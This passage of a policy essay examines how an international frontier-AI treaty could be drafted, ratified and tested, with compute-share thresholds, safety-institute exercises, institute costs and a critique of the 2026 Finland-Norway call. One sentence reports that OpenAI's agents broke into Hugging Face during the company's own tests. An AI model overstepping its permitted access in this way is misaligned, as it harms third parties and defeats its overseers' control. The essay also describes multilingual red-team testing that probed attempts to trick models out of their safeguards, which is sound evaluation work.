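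Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did in May 2026. Eunews reports that the convention needs five parties to enter into force, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the next four parties must be. Other countries, such as Kenya, can't join until the convention is in force, and then only by invitation and with every party's consent. The Budapest Convention grew to 82 parties under a similar rule, but that took 25 years.

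The convention is also a poor model for a frontier rule in other ways. Its title alone would probably keep China out. It lets each party decide how to deal with companies, so the EU will use the AI Act, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but the present administration is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve it.

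By contrast, every state can take part in the UN Dialogue, though the Center on International Cooperation argued that this makes agreement harder. The co-chairs are expected to look for common understandings on priorities at the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, but two days a year is not enough time to negotiate a testing clause.

A drafter can use more than one forum. The United States and China could exchange alerts now, while a wider group writes the testing duties into a treaty that any state may join uninvited from the day it opens. The parties could then report every year to the UN Dialogue. This would be much slower than a two-power deal for everything except the alerts, and it depends on both powers wanting the treaty.

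### How many ratifications, and whose

A treaty can require that a certain number of states ratify it before it takes effect, and that those states account for a certain share of the activity it regulates. The second requirement ensures that the treaty doesn't take effect without the states that matter most, but it also gives some of them a veto.

Suppose the treaty takes effect once its ratifiers hold share T of the activity. If a state with share s stays out, the others can reach at most 1 − s. That state can therefore block the treaty alone when

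1 − s < T

The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications to enter into force, including enough industrialised countries to cover at least 55% of all industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions, Russia for 17% and Japan for 8.5%.

| Who stays out | Share left | Can the protocol take effect at 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
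| Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes, just |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

At first, no country could block the Kyoto Protocol alone. Russia gained a veto when President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and it won concessions in return for ratifying. Governments nearly doubled the forest absorption that Russia could count towards its target, and in 2004 the EU backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Japan had less bargaining power because its emissions were just too small to give it a veto alone.

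The same calculation gives a different result for frontier AI, because the United States has about 75% of the compute, China 15% and the EU 5%.

| Threshold T | Can the United States block alone? | Can China block alone? | Smallest group that could bring the treaty into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No, 25% is left | No, 85% is left | United States alone, or China and the EU |
| 55% | Yes | No | United States alone |
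| 80% | Yes | No | United States and the EU |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | United States and China |

The United States loses its veto over the treaty's entry into force only if the compute threshold is 25% or lower. Even then, a treaty without the United States would cover at most a quarter of the world's compute. At Kyoto's 55%, the United States could meet the compute condition alone, and China could easily argue that the result was American.

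A 90% threshold would give each power a veto, but it has the advantage that neither would be bound until the other was. This would have answered the US Senate's objection to Kyoto that it let competitors free-ride. But the veto means there would be no treaty for as long as either power refused, as the present American administration does.

Drafters have to decide whether a Gulf data centre owned by an American company counts towards the host state's share of compute or the United States' share. The Kyoto Protocol used fixed emissions figures from 1990. Compute shares can change much faster, so drafters should probably fix them on the day governments adopt the text. Otherwise a state could acquire a veto by building data centres during the ratification period.

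If the treaty also required ratification by at least five states from each of the UN's five regional groups, the United States would keep its veto, because the compute condition would still apply. But it could no longer bring the treaty into force with a few allies, because at least 25 states would have to ratify, including five from Africa. A simple count doesn't guarantee African ratifications. The 60 that the Pandemic Agreement needs could all come from outside Africa.

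The regional condition would give no single country a veto. Africa has 54 UN members, so 50 would have to stay out to block the treaty. In Latin America and the Caribbean it would take 29 of 33, and in Eastern Europe 19 of 23. No African government could make the charge Russia made, since the others could ratify in its place. The condition would still cause delay, because parliaments are slow. More than a year after it opened for signature, the UN cybercrime convention had only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. Five African ratifications also wouldn't show that any African had helped to write the text.

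Naming the states that must ratify before a treaty takes effect is much riskier. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 listed countries, so any of them can block it, and it has not taken effect in 30 years. India was listed without its consent, and it rejected the treaty partly because the nuclear powers would not set a deadline for disarming.

Drafters can reduce the delay by letting different parts of the treaty take effect under different conditions. Testing duties could begin once the compute threshold is met, since they fall on the countries that have ratified. Limits that would mainly restrict future developers, such as a cap on training runs, could wait until the regional minimum is also met.

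The parties will also need to update the triggers, probably every year, and can't wait for new ratifications each time. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds vote tighten existing controls for all parties, provided that it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. An AI treaty could require majorities of both the states with frontier developers and the states without them. Since only the United States and China have frontier developers, a majority of that group means both, and each would have a veto over changes. This is hard to avoid, because if the other states could outvote them, they could walk away, as the losing side did in Dubai, and take most of the regulated activity with them.

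### Shared dangers and permanent exemptions

Sharing the benefits of a technology can spread the danger an agreement is meant to contain. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict sales, which made the treaty's promise of peaceful technology less valuable to the states that had complied.

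Frontier models raise the same problem more sharply because their weights are easy to copy and alter. An agreement should therefore not promise to share the weights of models that have failed a danger test. Letting recipients use a model on the developer's computers is safer, because the developer can detect and stop misuse, but it leaves them dependent on a foreign company and its government. Notice periods and independent rulings would make that dependence less arbitrary without ending it. Refusing access altogether also has a drawback, because governments that can't use American models will turn to Chinese open-weight ones.

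Lighter duties for poorer countries can also remain after those countries become rich. The Kyoto Protocol's list of countries with emissions targets left out South Korea even after it had done so. Pledges that governments set for themselves, as under the Paris Agreement, would let each government decide how much testing was enough. An exemption from testing would be worse than an exemption from cutting emissions, because a single dangerous model can do great harm. It would also attract developers, who could move their training runs to exempt countries much as shipowners register their vessels in countries with low taxes and light rules.

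The safest way to differentiate between countries is by who pays for testing. An African consortium that trains a model above the compute threshold would face the same test as Google, but an international fund would cover the cost and supply testers if the region had none. Reporting duties could be lighter for countries with no developer near the threshold, with full duties applying automatically once one of their developers crosses it. Campaigners who want the climate principle of differentiated responsibilities applied to AI may find this too modest. They could reasonably ask for more money, but they would have a much weaker case for letting a dangerous model go untested because of where it was built.

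## Deciding who drafts, who tests and who signs

Requiring ratifications from every region would bring African and Latin American states into a treaty, but it wouldn't give them any role beyond ratifying. Taking part in a safety agreement can mean writing the text, producing the evidence behind it, running the tests it requires, or signing it, and a government can do any of these without the others. South Africa helped draft the Budapest Convention but never ratified it, while Brazil joined without having taken part in the drafting.

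### Four ways to take part

| Activity | What a country gains | Signs that the participation is token |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | It can add subjects, strike out phrases and learn why each clause is there | The invitation arrives after others have settled the text, or delegates may comment but not propose amendments |
| Producing evidence | Harms in that country enter the record from which others write the rules | Local researchers collect the data and foreigners write the conclusions |
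| Running tests | Its officials can check a developer's claims and warn their own agencies | It supplies translators, while others choose the questions and keep the results |
| Signing | A vote among the parties, and a text it can hold others to | The organisers count its name and hold no further meetings |

Participation often becomes token without anyone intending it, because attending costs money. Suppose governments negotiate a treaty in four sessions a year, and flights and hotels cost $6,000 per delegate per session. Sending two delegates would cost a country $48,000 a year, and sending two from each of the 50 poorest countries would cost $2.4 million, which is very little for such an agreement. But two people can't follow three working groups that meet at the same time, and hosts often settle the hardest points in small groups late at night.

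Language is another obstacle. The UN has six official languages, but working drafts usually circulate first in English, so a delegation that has to wait for a French or Arabic version has less time to consult its capital. Organisers can fix this by opening the comment period only when every version is out.

The best single check of whether outsiders shaped a text is to look for a sentence that one of them changed, as Hansa Mehta changed the first article of the Universal Declaration. A good draft may need few changes, so organisers should also publish the proposals they rejected and their reasons. Funding matters less than control over the content. Europeans paid for much of the work on the San research code, but San leaders chose what went into it.

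### Who produces the evidence

The UN's scientific panel is the broadest attempt so far to share the work of producing evidence about AI. The General Assembly's resolution gives the panel's 40 members three-year terms, allows no more than two from the same country or institution, and requires one of the two co-chairs to come from a developing country. More than 2,600 people answered an open call, and the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed their applications. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a list balanced by region and sex, which the Assembly approved in full despite American opposition.

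Because of the limit of two members per country, the United States and China each have two of the panel's 40 seats. If countries had received seats in proportion to their computing power, the two would have had about 36 between them. The United States voted against the panel, although it has as many members as any country can.

The panel can represent regions but not every state, since at least 153 of the UN's 193 members have no national on it. A larger problem is that its members review existing research, most of which comes from a few rich countries. A Malawian member can point out that nobody has studied how a chatbot handles medical questions in Chichewa, but the panel would still have no evidence on it to review. Costa Rica's complaint about the concentration of evidence therefore applies to the research the panel reviews, even though its membership is mixed.

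Governments also have less power over this panel than over the IPCC, whose summaries they approve line by line. Delegates used that power in 1995 to reject the draft that priced a poor person's life below a rich person's. A government that thought the AI panel had chosen a biased measure could object to it but not block it. This limit is probably worth accepting for now, because the two governments with the most reason to soften findings about frontier models are also the two most powerful.

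### Who runs the tests

Ten members launched the network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described the country in February 2026 as the network's only member from the Global South. His description excludes Singapore, which belongs to the G77 but is richer than most of Europe. Thigo also said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies".

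Membership does not by itself enable a country to test much. Orembo welcomes Kenya's membership in the network and the scheme in which the country's communications regulator supervises new AI applications. But she thinks Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems and contribute its own tests.

The network's joint exercises better show what a smaller member can do. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model from Meta and found that small differences in method could noticeably change the scores. A treaty that requires tests will therefore need to specify how testers run them, or a developer could choose the laboratory whose method gives the most favorable results.

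Singapore led the second exercise, which nine members ran and wrote up in 2025. It worked like this:

1. The testers chose two open-weight models and five kinds of risk: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, infringement of intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards.
2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts so that they could test in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.
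3. An AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages graded them as well.
4. The testers compared the results across languages and checked where the two sets of grades disagreed.

The testers found that the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and were generally a little weaker outside English. The automated grader was also less reliable in some languages. A laboratory that tests only in English, or uses an AI model to grade answers that none of its staff can read, may therefore overrate its own safeguards. The testers also concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to local circumstances rather than translate them word for word.

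Here the network answered part of the complaint about scope, and a city-state without a leading frontier developer designed the method that larger countries used. But the five categories came from the safety institutes' usual list, and they would not cover an example given by Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some African languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a medical chatbot may misunderstand it and fail to recognise an emergency, even though it hasn't broken any safeguard.

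Kenya could also take part on equal terms because anyone can download an open-weight model. But the strongest models are closed, and as Orembo notes, the institutes have access to them only through voluntary arrangements with the companies. A country outside those arrangements gets the published summary, if there is one.

Research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America are also trying to fill the gap. In New Delhi in February 2026, they launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network, also called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. For the first year, they planned to test models in several languages, classify harms to women, advise governments that buy AI, improve evaluation methods and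 study health information systems.

These groups work closer to the people affected than a laboratory in London does, so they are well placed to find harms that its tests miss. But they can't make a company show them anything. Amir Banifatemi of the technology firm Cognizant said at the launch, "there is no penalty of not being safe". Language is also a huge task, since Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and Masakhane, a leading African language research effort, was working on 50. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, warned that several such networks were starting at once and urged them to coordinate.

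### What an African institute would cost

Orembo doesn't estimate the cost of the regional safety institute she wants the African Union to run. The budgets of existing institutes give a rough guide, though their governments announced these figures between 2024 and 2025 and may have changed them since.

| Institute | Announced budget | Approximate US dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | 88 million |
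| United States | $10 million for 2024 | 10 million |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | 8 million |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 7 million |

The three cheaper institutes drew on universities or government laboratories that already had buildings, computers and staff. An African institute would have to pay for more of this itself, so its costs would probably be higher than theirs.

The multilingual exercise used about 600 prompts per language, so the cost of the language work can be estimated separately. Suppose a translator needs 15 minutes per prompt, and two reviewers each spend five minutes on every answer from two models. That makes 150 hours of translation and 200 hours of review, which would cost $8,750 per language at $25 an hour. Testing 30 languages four times a year, with new prompts each time, would cost about $1 million a year.

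A modest institute might then need:

- $7 million for 70 staff, at an average of $100,000 each, since it would compete with companies for engineers
- $1 million for the language tests
- $4 million for computing power and the use of commercial models
- $3 million for premises, security and travel

The total is $15 million a year, but the salaries and computing costs are guesses, and the real figure could easily be $10 million or $30 million. At $15 million, it comes to less than $280,000 for each of Africa's 54 countries. The total is also less than a third of the ozone fund's initial annual budget, even before adjusting for inflation since 1990.

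For that money the institute could test how imported systems behave in African languages, clinics and welfare offices. It could not afford work that the British institute does with several times the money, such as testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. But the older institutes could share such results in return for findings they can't produce themselves.

Funding would be a problem, though not the hardest one. Outside donors pay for much of the African Union's work, and an institute that depended on an American company or the Chinese government would have trouble criticising its funder. A treaty fund could reduce the problem if recipients held half the votes, as they do in the ozone fund. The institute would also need access to closed models. African governments could agree to buy AI systems only from companies that had let the institute test them, and the Global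 South network's advice on procurement might help with this. The agreement would work much better if the larger buyers, such as Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa, acted together. They would also have to accept that slow testing could delay tools their hospitals want.

Malaysia has already started something similar in South-East Asia. It used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the regional association, to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Gobind Singh Deo, the Malaysian minister responsible, wanted a permanent body so that the work would outlast the governments that began it, and he wanted enforcement so that standards would not be merely "strong on paper".

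### Finland and Norway's call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026, is a good text for trying all this because it is short and its sponsors wanted support from every region.

It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and to give evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". It also asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross "capability thresholds".

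The text leaves a gap because a rule that requires tests before release would not have prevented one of the incidents behind the text. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's own tests.

The President of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), reports 22 leaders at the launch. They represented 20 countries, since two were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission.

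| Region | UN members | Countries at launch | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 43 | 11 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Asia | 47 | 5 | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 54 | 2 | Kenya, South Africa |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 1 | Canada |
| Oceania | 14 | 1 | Australia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 0 | |

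A quarter of Europe's states were on the list, but only one in 27 African states was. None of the Asian signatories was from South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live.

More governments joined within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September. By 25 September, Norway's official list had 26, including France, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) in Perspektif, a Turkish-language news site. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland were still not on the list. On 28 October the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, held an online meeting with leaders from 29 countries, though attending did not amount to endorsing a text.

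### The call against the five complaints

The complaint about content has very little basis. The text as published by the Office of the President of Finland does not mention democracy, individual liberty or even human rights, and the signatories ask only that people develop and use AI "in line with international law". Their central demand is that AI stay under human direction and control, which Xi Jinping has also called for. But the text is vague. The signatories warn of serious risks to safety and security without naming any outcome they want to prevent, such as a biological weapon, and they don't specify the capability thresholds. A government could later fill those gaps with parochial standards. Naming two or three thresholds would help most.

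The call's authorship is narrower than its list of signatories suggests. The Finnish announcement presents it as the work of Stubb and Støre, and describes the other leaders as having joined it. Some may have suggested changes beforehand, but nobody has said so publicly. The statement "remains open for endorsement", so a latecomer such as Barbados can add its name but cannot change the text. Late joiners to the Budapest Convention also accept an existing text, but they get a seat on its committee. The president's website published the call in English, Finnish and Swedish, which is natural for a Finnish office but doesn't help a ministry in Dakar or Montevideo.

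The third request partly makes up for this, since UN members would design the institution it calls for. The best change would be to announce a date on which any government may propose amendments, whether or not it has signed. The UN Dialogue in New York in May 2027 would be the obvious occasion.

The signatories clearly had the distribution complaint in mind. They wrote that better oversight must not lead to "widening the gap between countries" in who benefits from AI, and the request about access to expertise and evaluation meets part of Costa Rica's point. But nobody in particular has to pay for it, and there is no amount or deadline. Access to evaluation is also different from access to the models, which Nigeria wanted. The most useful change would be to name a sum. Twenty-six governments could found the African institute described above for less than $600,000 each a year, and one institute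 that hired people in 2027 would convince more governments than another statement about inclusion.

The signatories of this text are harder to accuse of a double standard because so few of them have frontier developers to restrain. None of the 20 countries at the launch is home to any of the leading ones. Kratsios could fairly describe the call as 20 governments asking for rules on other countries' companies, which reverses the usual charge.

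Ahmed Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, pointed out a different inconsistency. Finland joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2012, destroyed more than a million of them, and has since withdrawn because Russia never joined. Nine days before Stubb's October meeting, a Finnish colonel said the army wanted to buy a million new ones. Finland withdrew openly and for a serious reason, so this isn't ordinary hypocrisy. But Stubb was asking other countries to support limits on a technology when the two main powers had accepted none, and he had judged such limits on mines too dangerous for Finland. An Indian official could cite the same reasoning against him.

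The signatories can't do much about landmines in an AI text. But because the first request covers only companies, they could promise to apply the same tests to the AI that their own ministries and armed forces use. Germany, Turkey and Australia all have armies large enough for that promise to restrict them in practice. According to Perspektif, Stubb has spoken of the danger of lethal attacks by AI-controlled weapons, but the call doesn't mention such weapons.

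The remaining issue is scope, because the call leaves out Orembo's harms, such as the credit score that shuts out a market trader. A call about frontier models doesn't have to cover them all, and one that tried would probably end up like the New Delhi declaration. The phrase "trusted evaluation" for all regions could be stretched to include tests of how models behave in local use. A firmer answer would be to add a few words to the first request, so that developers test a model in the main languages of the countries where they release it. Each round of tests would cost under $9,000 per language, which any frontier company could afford.

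### Speed against breadth

Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed the leaders' calls but thought they asked for too little. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) argued that the urgency required every country to act at once. He wanted licences for AI companies, criminal liability for their executives, a halt to AI that improves itself, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. On this view, the models get stronger while signatures are collected from six continents.

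The objection is strong. In February 2026, the New Delhi panel that discussed the ASEAN network thought governments had 12 to 24 months, until some point between early 2027 and early 2028, to set up effective governance before AI outran the means of testing and controlling it. The UN cybercrime convention took five years from the vote that started it to an adopted text, and it is still far from taking effect. Governments that began a similar process today would, at the same pace, adopt a treaty in about December 2031.

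Aguirre's remedy avoids the delay because each country can legislate alone, but it has the same problem as the carbon border levy. If the European Union shut out models that failed its tests, Indian developers would have to meet European rules that they had no part in writing. A country with a market as small as Iceland's could not put the same pressure on foreign developers.

Small groups draft faster, but they don't necessarily write stronger texts. The Paris Declaration came only seven weeks after the Finnish and Norwegian call, but it created no enforceable obligation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked teeth. The signatories wanted AI to be "widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026), but most of the people this phrase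 covers had no part in drafting it.

Others doubt that a single text is the right goal. Andrew Wyckoff argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (February 2025) that only a network of many bodies can keep pace with AI. He proposed expanding that network and giving poorer countries better access to the organisations that write technical standards. A network suits testing well, since the safety institutes ran their joint exercises without a treaty. It suits a promise to halt much less well, because a developer facing several overlapping bodies can wait for the most lenient one.

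Speed and breadth also conflict less than they seem to. Negotiations slow down as more governments gain the power to block them, and eight governments can come from eight regions as easily as from one. Finland and Norway could have asked Barbados and Pakistan, whose concerns were close to the text's own, to help write the call, and this would probably have delayed it by only a few days. Whatever the sponsors' reasons, the pace of AI didn't force them to leave regions out.

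Some waiting is unavoidable. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the New Delhi panel how long regulators took to set a safe distance for aircraft flying behind an Airbus A380, whose wake can throw them about. They first had to test distances under different conditions. AI testers will likewise need months to agree on what counts as "substantial" help with a weapon, and governments that weren't among the first drafters can examine the rest of the text in the meantime.

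Six to ten governments from different regions could write a first text in a few weeks and publish it as a draft in all six UN languages. Other governments would have 90 days to propose amendments, and the drafters would have to answer each one in writing. Willing countries could start on the tests immediately. After a year, all the countries that had joined would revise the text, with equal votes. The Montreal Protocol developed roughly this way. A minority of states signed it in 1987, and within three years the parties had amended it to add the fund that brought in China and India.

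The main risk is that the revision never happens, because the first signatories will already have a text they like and some of them will be busy. They can guard against this by giving the original text an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they revise it with the newcomers.

The number of governments needed at the start also depends on whom the rule restrains. A duty to test existing frontier models falls on American and Chinese companies, so a small group can draft it fairly if the United States and China are willing to take part. A cap on future training runs would mostly restrict countries that have not yet built a frontier model. India and Pakistan have already objected to that idea, and a group that wrote such a cap without them would deserve the charge of imperialism.
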